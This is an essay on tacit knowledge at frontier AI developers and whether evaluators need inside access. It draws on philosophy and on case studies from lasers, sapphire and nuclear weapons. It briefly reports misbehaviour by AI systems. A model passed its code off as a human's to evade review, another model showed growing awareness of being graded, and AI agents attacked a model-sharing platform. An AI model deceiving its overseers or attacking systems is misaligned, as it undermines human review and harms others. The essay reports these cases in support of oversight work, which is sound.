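# Tacit Knowledge of Frontier AI Models and the Limits of Written Disclosure

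## What developers learn about their models and the argument for going inside

Frontier developers are the companies, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their staff learn a great deal about a model while they train, test and use it, but only some of that reaches the documents outsiders can read. Part of the rest may be tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge that its holder has not put or cannot put into words that would let someone else use it. How much of the undisclosed knowledge is tacit became a practical question in autumn 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it aimed to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a developer's systems and what the developer understands.

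When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, for example, it published a system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) is over 300 pages long, but its general account of training takes up less than one page. Anthropic states that it trained the model on a proprietary mix of public web pages, public and private datasets and text generated by other models, that it removed duplicates and filtered the data, and that it then did substantial further training to bring the model's behaviour into line with the values in the company's "constitution".

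A team at Anthropic that has followed this model through months of training may remember which intermediate versions misbehaved, what they changed in response, and which test results they never quite trusted. An official who has only the card sees results that come, unless Anthropic notes otherwise, from the final version. The official can read that Anthropic judged the model to fall short of its threshold for help with novel biological and chemical weapons, and that this was "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic spends about fifteen pages on the tests behind that judgment, but it is harder to learn from them how close the call felt to the people who made it.

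The official also lacks some much more mundane information. Until a correction on June 25, the card's summary put alignment risk (roughly, the risk that the model itself acts against people's intentions) at "low", while the body put it at "very low". Anyone at the company could have quickly cleared up the discrepancy.

Some officials can rely on more than a model's card. The UK AI Security Institute, a British government body, ran its own tests on Mythos 5, and Anthropic published some of the findings. In the United States, Fortune (2026) described a federal framework that reportedly includes a 30-day review, during which submitted models are kept in high-security environments.

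### How a frontier model is made, and what record each stage leaves

Pretraining comes first. The developer trains a neural network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Staff follow progress through the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts. If the model gives probability $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ to each token that does in fact come next, then over $N$ tokens

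$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

and the perplexity is $e^{L}$. Lower is better for both. The engineers who run the job watch the loss as it falls, deal with hardware faults and sudden jumps, and decide whether to carry on, go back to an earlier saved copy (a checkpoint) or change the data. They leave plenty of records in the form of logs, code and checkpoints, but very little of it leaves the building. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released OpenAI's internal perplexity measurements that November. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote that the decision took some consideration, because the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands.

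Later training, or post-training, turns the text predictor into an assistant or an agent. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as coding problems, a grader (often another program) scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Capability gains increasingly come from post-training, according to Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a news account of that year's International AI Safety Report.

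What people learn in post-training is scattered. The contract workers who compare answers and try to provoke bad ones see one part of the model's behaviour. The researchers who build the tasks see another, including which tasks a model can pass by cheating. The company keeps the training data and transcripts, usually far more than anyone will read, but the reason someone changed a grader may be recorded only in a chat thread or not at all. Developers publish some of what they learn. For example, Anthropic measured Mythos 5's awareness of being graded and reported that it rose during training and differed between groups of coding tasks.

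Evaluation overlaps with training and is heaviest just before release. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that these tests inform whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards are released with it and what the next round of safety training should cover. It also explains that calling a model safer than its predecessor means the new model scored better on a set of tests that someone built. The people who ran the tests know which items were faulty and how much work went into elicitation, the effort to get a model to show the most it can do. Outsiders mostly get a score and a description of the method. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) objects that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of a test or lets a reader tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

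Meanwhile the developer's own employees have begun to use the model. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that built it. They stress that the internal version may have fewer safeguards than the public one, or no training to refuse harmful requests, and may have permission to change code or launch training runs. Staff see how it behaves over days of real work. Anthropic publishes some of what its staff see. Its card has a section for casual reports from pilot use and five worked examples of Mythos 5 falling short of human researchers. In one of them, the model tried to pass its code off as a human's to avoid a second review. Outsiders can't tell how many similar episodes were never written up. Kwon and Casper point out that a released product generates user reports, press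 coverage and scrutiny from competitors, but internal use generates none of these.

Releasing a model spreads knowledge about it widely but unevenly. In June 2026, most customers got Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with extra safeguards. When those safeguards detect a cybersecurity request, they route it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A member of the public trying to measure the new model's hacking ability would therefore often have been testing the old one. Anthropic and a small number of trusted partners could test Mythos 5 directly.

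OpenAI's list of what it would open to outside assessors is a fair inventory of where this knowledge sits. The list, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, covers saved checkpoints, code, the data used to train and test models, monitoring tools, technical documents, and discussions with the staff who did the work. Everything except the discussions is a file or a system that someone could in principle copy. Much of the disagreement is about whether the discussions add anything that isn't in the files.

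### What developers write down for outsiders

Besides system cards, developers write safety frameworks and risk reports. A safety framework is a standing policy, written before any particular model exists, that sets out which abilities would be dangerous, how the developer will test for them and what precautions it will then take. Anthropic calls its own the Responsible Scaling Policy. In a risk report, the developer argues that the risks from its models are acceptable. California and EU law now require developers to produce some of this material. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises the requirements for laboratory staff.

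A risk report is often less self-contained than it looks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR writes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it had a version with five passages Anthropic had cut from the public text, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. For an earlier review, of a 2025 pilot report, METR also interviewed key employees. So even an expert reader with the fuller text wanted to question people directly. That could mean the knowledge was hard to write down, or equally that the first draft had left things out.

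### The argument in five premises

People who want regulators or evaluators inside the companies usually give several reasons at once. One line of reasoning depends on the nature of the knowledge itself, and it has five premises:

1. Developers know risk-relevant things that their documents omit.
2. Their staff have not put part of this into words, or cannot.
3. That part bears on decisions regulators must take.
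4. Required documents cannot carry it.
5. Hands-on access to the models, or work alongside the staff, can.

The conclusion is that regulators need either hands-on access, meaning the ability to run, probe or modify a model themselves, or people working inside the developers. This conclusion follows only if the same knowledge satisfies every premise. An engineer's feel for when a training run is about to go wrong may well be hard to put into writing, but it may also be of no use to an official. OpenAI's loss figures clearly matter to anyone trying to pace AI development, but they fit in a small chart. Supporters who cite the engineer's feel to defend premise 2 and the loss figures to defend premise 3 have not shown that any one piece of knowledge satisfies both.

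Few people dispute that developers know more than they publish (premise 1). Anthropic openly acknowledges this in its October announcement, explaining that some safety-relevant information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Still, the gap between what developers know and what they publish may be smaller than the premise suggests, because developers may not understand their models very well. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* quotes the International AI Safety Report's finding that how models acquire new capabilities is often difficult to predict, "even for developers".

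Premise 1 would also look weaker if outsiders with deep access kept finding that the published record had left out nothing important. After a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that, except where it noted otherwise, it had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. That statement is about METR's own report, so it is better evidence that an outsider can publish what matters after looking inside than that the companies had already published it.

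Premise 2 combines the claim that staff *have not* written some things down with the claim that they *cannot*. A regulator's request could solve only the first problem. The premise would fail if staff could hand over nearly everything missing from the documents as existing numbers, files or messages, or could write it down on request well enough for a stranger to use. METR's two dozen questions did get answers, which is weak evidence that they could. Much of the existing case for access does not need premise 2. Brundage and colleagues do argue that interpreting the details takes expert judgement, but they rely at least as much on confidentiality and on the poor record of self-assessment by companies in other industries, and neither of those reasons depends on tacit knowledge.

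Whether the unwritten part matters to regulators (premise 3) depends on what they have to decide, such as whether to delay a release, investigate an incident, or believe a company that claims to be keeping its commitments. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, argues that many of the worst risks come from decisions about how to set up a training run or a reinforcement-learning task, so the critical moment for government may come long before release. Von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap* suggests that only people close to frontier development may be able to anticipate novel risks. Both claims are plausible but not demonstrated. The unwritten knowledge could instead be mostly craft that makes training cheaper or more reliable and that a rival would pay for. The clearest evidence against the premise would be regulators who acquired the knowledge and then made the same decisions they would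 have made without it.

Premise 4, that required documents cannot carry the knowledge, is the premise most open to test. Michael Bennett, in an essay on continuous supervision, argues that periodic inspections and standardised reports alone are not enough for a complex, fast-moving industry. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues put more faith in reporting. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, they propose that developers pass safety-critical information to government and others. At least one good example supports their view. Within two days of OpenAI publishing its loss data for 13 models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line with one bend to the data. They found that the loss fell about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times faster. They did this from outside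 the company, and also discussed what further data would help.

A single chart is an easy case. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, is a harder one because it added a largely qualitative section on users' experiences. If an outsider can learn from such a section roughly what the users learned, premise 4 is doubtful, at least for impressions of that kind. Legislators can also change what they require, so the shortcomings of current documents show little about what better ones could convey.

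Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states premise 5, the remedy, most directly, arguing that evaluators with access like an employee's can watch models take shape in training, follow the decisions that govern them and talk to staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds the example of the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked a platform for sharing models. Apollo, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the incident because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, so it had an interest in the conclusion. Premise 5 also covers both earlier access and working inside the developer's offices, and the example supports the first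 more clearly than the second.

The argument for going inside would fail if evaluators learned only what they could have learned by requesting the right documents. It would also fail if they learned a great deal but could not pass it on. Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

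Other critics doubt that the knowledge would do much good even if it were passed on. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it lacks independence, staff and any authority that Anthropic could not revoke. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedding may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions. Leicht favours embedding but worries about capture, in which overseers gradually adopt the outlook of the people they oversee. Leicht also grants that the familiarity that makes evaluators useful inside a laboratory makes them less adversarial towards it.

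## Tacit, secret, unrecorded and unsettled knowledge

Premise 2 contains both a *has not* and a *cannot*, and the word "tacit" is used for both. The physical chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, in *The Tacit Dimension*, starts from "the fact that we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can pick a face they know out of a million, but usually can't say how they do it. A better way of asking can draw out at least some of this knowledge, so not all of it is a *cannot*. Bartholomaei (2005) points out in *To Know is to Be* that police forces get witnesses to rebuild a face by choosing among pictures of noses, mouths and so on, and a witness who could not have described the suspect ends up with a fair likeness. Bartholomaei also cites a review by Hedesstrom and Whitley, who found that some writers on management use "tacit" for what is difficult to articulate, and others for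 anything that nobody has articulated yet.

In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) argues that the difficulty goes deeper than a lack of vocabulary. Skills are the striking case, since people can know how to ride a bicycle or swim without being able to tell how they keep their balance or stay afloat. Polanyi explains this in terms of attention. A cyclist relies on a sense of many small movements in order to attend to something else, such as the road. Polanyi calls awareness of the road "focal" and awareness of the movements "subsidiary". We can tell what we attend to focally, but we are "uncertain, or entirely ignorant" of the things we only rely on. If we turn our whole attention to one of them, it loses the meaning it had as part of the ride.

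In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2010) describes a test for touch typists, which is to write out the three rows of letters on a keyboard without looking at it. Most can't, although their fingers find every key and the layout is printed on the keyboard. So a person's inability to state something is poor evidence that no record of it exists, and the makers of AI models keep an unusual number of logs and transcripts where such a record might be found.

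Gilbert Ryle's *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945) describes a different obstacle. A clever chess player teaches a poor opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all but still plays badly, because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. Ryle concludes that knowing how to do something differs from knowing that something is the case, and that no number of facts amounts to a skill. His main argument is a regress. If acting intelligently required first considering the right maxim, then choosing and considering that maxim, which can also be done well or badly, would require a further maxim, and nobody could ever begin. "We can be instructed in truths, we can only be disciplined in methods," Ryle writes, and by discipline he means exercises, with examples and correction.

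Polanyi's cyclist, who can't explain how he rides, supports premise 2 of the argument for going inside, that staff cannot put some things into words. Ryle's chess player supports premise 4, that documents cannot convey those things, because he has told his listener everything and the listener still can't use it. Ryle even allows that it is always possible in principle to state why a skilled person tends to succeed. Either obstacle can occur without the other. For example, a developer's staff might write down all they know about judging a suspicious test result, and an official might learn every line and still be unable to judge one.

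An official needs to be able to judge evidence about models, but doesn't have to be able to train one. Judging evidence is a smaller skill than building models, though on Ryle's account it would still take practice. Ryle notes that people sometimes give good advice about things they do badly themselves, and that advising well takes extra abilities: the "ability to abstract, ability to express and ability to impress". The engineer who is best at rescuing a training run may therefore be a poor choice to interview about it.

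### If knowing how is a kind of knowing that

Ryle's distinction would matter less if skill were factual knowledge after all, since documents are good at conveying facts. Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, argue that it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out their argument, which begins with grammar. "Marie knows how to play the piano" looks like "Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper". In both sentences a question follows the verb "knows". On the standard account of such sentences, Mary knows where to find the newspaper if she knows some fact that answers the question, for example that the station kiosk sells it. If "how" works in the same way as "where", Marie knows how to play the piano if she knows a fact that answers the question of how she could play it. In general, for a person $S$ and an activity $\varphi$,

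$$S \text{ knows how to } \varphi \iff \text{for some way } w,\ S \text{ knows that } w \text{ is a way for } S \text{ to } \varphi$$

One way is enough. Someone who knows a single recipe for pasta knows how to make pasta.

Ryle's regress does not obviously refute this, because it assumes that people must consider a fact before they can act on it. The philosopher Carl Ginet had already observed that someone leaving a room turns the knob, and so uses the knowledge that this opens the door, without thinking about it. The argument from grammar is weaker. Russian has a verb for knowing how to do something, and that verb never takes a question or a that-clause, so the structure of English sentences may be a poor guide to what skill is. Defenders reply that the Russian sentence is true in exactly the same cases as its English translation.

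The harder problem is that a person can apparently know the relevant fact and still lack the skill. Suppose a swimming instructor points at a swimmer and tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The statement is true and the beginner believes it, but the beginner still cannot swim. Stanley and Williamson reply that the beginner knows the fact but does not grasp it in the practical way that a swimmer does, which they call a "practical mode of presentation". Critics find this notion obscure, or suspect that it reintroduces knowing how under another name. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that it does not solve the problem, and Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, sees no reason to take the whole proposal seriously.

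Even if Stanley and Williamson are right that a skill consists in knowing a fact, it doesn't follow that a good enough manual could teach it. A text can state the fact about how to swim, but the reader may still need weeks in the pool to grasp it in the practical way. The encyclopedia compares this to the difference between witnessing a murder and hearing about it from the prosecutor. Both people know that the murder happened, but the one who was told lacks what the witness got by seeing it.

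Written instructions are sometimes enough. The philosopher Yuri Cath imagines a man who knows almost nothing about light fittings and reads accurate instructions for changing a bulb. Cath argues that the man then knows how to change one, even though the rest of the manual is misleading and he was lucky to read an accurate page. Intuitions about the case differ, but the dispute is over whether such luck rules out knowing how. Carlotta Pavese, who defends a version of Stanley and Williamson's view, has an account that would explain why changing a bulb is easier to learn from a text than swimming. Pavese models the practical grasp of a task on a computer program, which breaks the task down into operations that the system can already carry out. The man can already grip and turn things, but a beginning swimmer cannot yet perform the component movements. If this is right, how much skill a text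 can pass on depends on what the reader can already do. A page on how a developer elicited a model's best performance might be enough for METR's evaluators and nearly useless to an official who has never run a test.

### What stops people from saying it

Collins sorts tacit knowledge by what keeps people from making it explicit. The weakest kind is *relational* knowledge, which people could state but don't because of how they relate to one another. They may keep secrets, or leave out an essential detail because they assume the listener already knows it, which Collins calls "mismatched saliences". Making the knowledge explicit may also cost too much. An old warehouseman can walk to any part a customer describes but could not list where everything is. The firm could replace his knowledge with numbered racks and a catalogue, but may decide that a reliable warehouseman is cheaper. Collins thinks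 people could make any single piece of relational knowledge explicit but never all of it at once, because there will always be new secrets and new gaps that nobody has noticed.

*Somatic* tacit knowledge is tacit because of the limits of human bodies and brains. Polanyi's own bicycle is the standard case, and Polanyi supplied the rule for riding it. To correct a lean of angle $\alpha$ at speed $v$, the rider must steer a curve whose radius $r$ satisfies

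$$r \propto \frac{v^{2}}{\alpha}$$

No one rides by this formula, because the rider would fall before finishing the calculation. Collins suggests that a rider could follow the rule from a booklet on a small asteroid with almost no gravity, where falling takes much longer. A robot with quick enough reactions could follow it on Earth. Collins makes a similar point about chess. Grandmasters don't have time to calculate as far ahead as a computer does, so they rely on patterns they can't fully explain. Some of what a developer's staff know may be like this. An engineer who sees at a glance that a training run is going wrong may be unable to say why, while a program might be able to work out the reason from the same logs.

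Collins considers *collective* tacit knowledge the strongest kind. It lies in society, and individuals draw on it, as Taber (2013) explains in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, a review of the book. For example, people who follow the rule "do not walk too close to others in the street" must judge what counts as too close in different circumstances. They need further rules for recognising those circumstances, and nobody could list them all. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins gives the example of a master baker. Machines can do much of the baker's work, but deciding how far a loaf may depart from the ideal depends on what bakers and their customers accept. Collins holds that nobody can make this kind of knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee".

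Collins's claim was bold in 2010 and looks harder to defend now. Language models have since learned many unstated social conventions from text alone, which suggests that text does carry collective knowledge if there is enough of it. Regulators can make less use of this finding than Collins's critics can, because no official could read that much text.

Developers have their own collective knowledge. When staff decide whether an odd transcript shows misbehaviour or only a quirk, or whether a result is solid enough to publish, they probably rely on standards they absorbed from colleagues. An outsider could absorb these standards too by spending long enough at the company, but that would be a strange way to start for a regulator who might want to question them.

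Collins warns that all three kinds of knowledge feel the same to the learner, who gets each by spending time with someone who has it. This affects the case for access, because an evaluator may return from three months in a developer's offices convinced that no document could have taught the same things. What the evaluator learned might still have been a secret, or a detail no one had thought to mention, and a letter asking the right question could have obtained either.

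### Tacit, or not worth writing down

The economists Cowan, David and Foray (2000) take this suspicion much further in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, where they offer what they call "the skeptical economist's guide to 'tacit knowledge'". They study codification, which means turning what people know into text, data or code that others can use without them. In their scheme, which Bartholomaei sets out, some knowledge is already codified, some is impossible to articulate, and some could be articulated but has not been. Other writers had called this third kind tacit, and the economists ask whether it would stay tacit if the cost of writing it down fell or someone had more reason to do it.

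Part of this middle group has what they call a displaced codebook. The members of a close-knit group once learned a shared code, perhaps from manuals or old documents, and no longer look anything up. An outsider hears the jargon, sees no manual and concludes that the group relies on tacit knowledge. This is common in laboratories. A message such as "the March run got worse on long tasks after we swapped the grader" is explicit to anyone who knows which run, which tasks and which grader. A glossary and a few dates would let many more people understand it.

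The economists' point about incentives applies with some force to AI developers. A developer pays the whole cost of writing up what its staff have learned, while much of the benefit goes to regulators, the public and, if the write-up gets out, competitors. It would therefore leave a good deal unwritten even if writing it down were easy. This makes missing documents weak evidence that the knowledge is hard to write down, and a legal duty could change what the company finds worth recording.

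Their framework is less convincing on what happens when someone reads the codebook. Ryle describes a pupil who accepts the premises of an argument but cannot see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds that if the premises are true, then the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this too but still cannot see it, and no number of added statements helps. Polanyi similarly thought that formulas, maps and graphs mean nothing without a person to judge how they apply. The economists can fairly reply that they never imagined a reader who starts with no knowledge, but they then concede that a text codifies something only for certain readers. Bartholomaei also finds it unclear whether anyone could fully articulate a taste or a sound, and objects that the framework explains little about how people pass on the knowledge that really is tacit.

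*The transformative effects of tacit technological knowledge* uses the words and phrases in US patents from 1940 to 2020 to measure tacitness and its gradual codification. Before 1980, highly tacit inventions were spread evenly across inventors, organisations and regions. Afterwards, their inventors became relatively rare and clustered in particular fields and places. Because patents are texts, the method can detect only tacitness that shows in the wording. Still, the pattern is consistent with people writing down much of what was once tacit while a few groups hold the rest.

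### Four reasons, four remedies

A regulator who finds a gap in a document mainly needs to know what would fill it. Collins's categories of tacit knowledge are hard to use for this, because relational knowledge alone calls for three different remedies.

| Why the document lacks it | Nearest of Collins's kinds | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Secret: someone knows it and withholds it | Relational | Legal power to demand it |
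| Unrecorded: someone could state it, but nobody wrote it down | Relational | Duties to keep records |
| Unstatable: someone knows it but cannot put it into words | Somatic or collective | Contact with the people and the model |
| Unsettled: the insiders do not know it either | Relational, if anything | More research |

Collins includes in relational knowledge some things that nobody yet recognises, such as a detail of an early laser that scientists copied without knowing that it mattered. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that this is hard to count as tacit knowledge, since no one seems to have had the knowledge at all. The objection is sound, and it matters in practice because an official can't learn from a company's staff something the staff have never found out, however much contact they have.

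After working with a new model for two weeks, a researcher at a frontier developer might tell a visiting official that it "feels different" from the last one. Nothing in the system card would explain the remark.

Perhaps the researcher knows exactly why. The team changed a grader so that it gave more credit for finishing a task and less for stopping to ask permission, and the company regards the change as a trade secret. An official who can legally require a list of training changes between the two models, under a promise of confidentiality, would find the answer in that list. The official might never learn it by sitting beside the researcher for a month. Some of the laser scientists Collins interviewed answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, and an employee bound by a confidentiality agreement has better reasons to hold back than they did. But the official has to know what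 to ask for, so broad requests ("every change to the graders") work better than narrow ones.

Knowledge may also go unrecorded because no one asked for it. A researcher may have noticed that the new model tends to edit files before explaining its plan, and could give three examples from last week, but never wrote them down because no form had a place for them. A later demand for documents would produce nothing. A duty to keep dated notes of unexpected behaviour, with the transcripts attached, would have put the examples on record. Anthropic already does something like this voluntarily when it publishes casual reports from pilot use. Mismatched saliences limit such duties, because whoever designs the form must guess what staff would otherwise leave out. Follow-up questions, like the two dozen METR sent to Anthropic, can correct some of the bad guesses.

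If the researcher tries to explain and can't, the official should find out whether there is anything to explain. One way is to remove the model names from 100 pairs of transcripts, each with one from the old model and one from the new, and ask the researcher which is which. Someone guessing would get about 50 right, and would score at least 65 less than once in 500 attempts. A researcher who scores 80 and cannot name a single clue is like Polanyi's witness, who knows the face and can't describe it. Contact is then the natural remedy. The official could learn to see the difference by sorting transcripts alongside the researcher and being corrected, which is close to what Ryle meant by discipline.

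Even here, a developer may be able to train a program to sort the transcripts and hand over that program instead, although nobody could say which features it uses. Collins counts building a machine that does the task as one way of making knowledge explicit. Sorting the transcripts, whether by program or by trained official, would not yet show whether the difference matters for safety.

The last possibility is that the insiders know no more than the official. The researcher may sort the transcripts no better than chance, in which case the feeling might have come from a new interface or an unusually hard fortnight's work. Or the researcher may sort them perfectly while no one at the company knows whether the difference carries over to settings they haven't tried, such as long tasks without supervision. An official using legal powers would then be told, truthfully, that the company doesn't know,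 and one relying on contact with insiders would hear a hunch, possibly stated with more confidence than it deserves. Finding out requires giving both models the same tasks under the same conditions. The International AI Safety Report found that developers themselves have difficulty predicting how new capabilities arise, so a fair share of what looks like hidden knowledge may turn out to be unsettled.

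A single remark can have several of these explanations at once. The change to the grader may be secret and the file edits unrecorded, while nobody has studied the effect on long tasks. Companies also have a reason to present secret knowledge as tacit, because an official who believes them will stop asking for it in writing. The official can guard against this by starting with the quickest remedies. Demanding the list of training changes and asking the researcher for examples might take a week, and the sorting test perhaps a day more. If the researcher can still tell the models apart after that but can't say how, the official has a much better reason to ask to work on site.

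## Whether written instructions can pass on a skill

The examples of cycling and swimming make it plausible that some skills can't be learned from a text, but they don't show how common such skills are in technical work. The best evidence comes from a few studies of people who tried to copy something difficult that others had already done.

### The laser that nobody built from the literature

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA (transversely excited atmospheric) laser, a gas laser that ran at much higher pressure than anyone else had managed. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

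Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how other laboratories learned to build the TEA laser. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, by asking each to name the others. He then sent a questionnaire to every British physics department and searched grant applications and citations, but found no others. He interviewed staff at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain. The laser suited this kind of study because there is little room to dispute whether a laboratory has one working.

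None of the people Collins spoke to had built a TEA laser from written sources alone, even counting unpublished drafts and internal reports, although several had tried. Every laboratory that succeeded after the Canadians had been in contact with one that already had a working laser. Collins mapped twelve such links, and four of them involved someone moving between laboratories for an extended period. The rest relied on visits and telephone calls, often several, because a group would return from a visit, fail, and have to ask again. Twice, people tried to learn from someone who had "all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and they failed too.

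Authors left some things out of their papers on purpose. They wrote the early articles mainly to claim priority, and a member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains "enough to show that you've done it" but never enough for a reader to catch up. Other omissions were unintentional. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins describes a large capacitor that had to sit close to the laser's top electrode. Anyone who had visited a working laboratory would build a metal frame to hold it there, but someone with only the circuit diagram would put such a heavy object on the bench, and the lead would then be too long for the laser to work.

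Written information could also mislead. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes, which gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely. A second laboratory found this impossibly difficult. But a third had a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American group had one that used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimates that cooperation between the British groups could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

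Instructions such as "keep the lead short" and "a rough shape will do" are easy to write down once someone has noticed that they matter, unlike the cyclist's knowledge of how to balance. In the terms of the previous section, much of what the visits supplied was secret or unrecorded, and only some of it was impossible for anyone to state.

There were things about building the laser that nobody knew. One developer of a later version had four contradictory theories of how it worked. A British group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a successful laser, could not get it to work or find out what was wrong, and gave up. No document could have helped them much, because the laboratories that had succeeded did not understand why their lasers worked.

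By the time Collins wrote, a much better article had appeared, with scale drawings, photographs, and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory that set out to follow it first telephoned the authors to check that the tolerances were correct. After the call, it decided to make the electrodes from a different material. Collins did not yet know whether the attempt would succeed, so his study compares personal contact with poor papers more than with good ones. Here, too, the contact was a phone call, which is much less than working in someone else's laboratory.

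Collins thinks the field he chose was probably unusually favourable to his argument. It was a new experimental field, and little of the craft was yet part of a physicist's training. He also accepts that a laboratory could have reinvented the laser without reading anything.

### Twenty years of failing to match a measurement

The second case concerns how long a crystal rings. If a small cylinder of sapphire vibrates at frequency $f$, the size of the vibration after time $t$ is

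$$A(t) = A_0\, e^{-\pi f t / Q}$$

where $A_0$ is its size at the start and $Q$ is the quality factor. A higher $Q$ means a slower decay. At 40,000 vibrations a second, about right for the small samples in question, a crystal with a $Q$ of $10^8$ takes around 13 minutes to fall to 37% of its starting vibration. With a $Q$ of $2 \times 10^7$ it takes less than three.

For about twenty years, a group at Moscow State University had reported $Q$ values for sapphire of up to $4 \times 10^8$. Physicists designing gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors made from a very high-$Q$ material, so several groups elsewhere tried to repeat the measurement. Until the summer of 1999, none of them got above about $5 \times 10^7$. Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, followed the University of Glasgow group that finally did.

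Members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow in the summer of 1998, and soon afterwards a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Chekhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high $Q$. Chekhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group tried twenty ways of suspending it over three weeks but could not get above about $2 \times 10^7$. When they wrote to tell him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and replied that the piece was not as good as he had said. In June 1999 he came back with another, and after a week's work they measured a $Q$ above $10^8$. By September a member of the Glasgow group had repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

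Most of the difficulty was in suspending the crystal without letting the support drain its energy. Chekhov used a much shorter thread than the Glasgow group had, so he wasted fewer attempts. He also settled for a poorer vacuum in exploratory runs, which halved the pumping time. The thread needed a little grease where it touched the crystal, and he sometimes greased it by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group found that this worked well with some people's skin and not at all with others', and began recording in their notebooks whose grease they had used.

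The Russians had already published part of this. Their book recommended a fatty film on the thread, with pork fat as an example, and included a diagram of a crystal on a very short suspension. But a reader could easily take the diagram as schematic, and nothing in print explained how much grease was enough. One Glasgow experimenter judged, from the look of the band of grease left on the crystal, that too little grease had caused a slightly disappointing reading. That judgement is more likely to be knowledge that people cannot put into words than anything in the laser study.

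Collins sorts the knowledge that passed between the groups into five kinds, a finer division than the three he used later. He places the vacuum and the length of thread among things that people had concealed or not thought to mention. He finds no examples of the deepest kind, which people can acquire only by growing up in a practice, because both groups were already physicists who shared a scientific language.

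The Glasgow scientists thought the main thing they had learned was patience. Before Chekhov came, they would have accepted a value after getting it several times in one morning, but he would go on for days, changing the set-up by tiny amounts. Collins thinks experimenters could put a good part of this lesson in writing by reporting how difficult their work had been, for example that they needed 17 months and about 165 runs to get a result the first time, and that a new sample now takes around seven. A developer could do the same in a system card by reporting how many people worked on elicitation for a dangerous-capability test, for how long, and how many approaches failed before they got the best score.

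Contact with Moscow was not strictly necessary either. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had replicated the Russian result independently, using a different kind of support.

### Weapons programmes that had the documents

MacKenzie and Spinardi, two sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, applied the idea to nuclear weapons. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they argued in 1995 that governments could, in a sense, uninvent the bomb. Textbook physics would survive disarmament, but the designers' skills exist only in the designers. If the designers all died without training successors, a later generation would have to repeat something like the original process of invention.

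MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* gives a fuller account, based on unclassified interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of weapons laboratories and on the histories of national programmes. The first plan for Los Alamos, the wartime American laboratory, provided for 43 people. Less than three years later its technical staff numbered about 3,000, largely because engineering tasks that had looked trivial turned out to be difficult. A spy gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the first American bomb, but copying it took four years, slightly longer than the original project. Britain had an even better start, since more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos and helped to write a manual from memory. Its copy took five years and turned out to be a different design.

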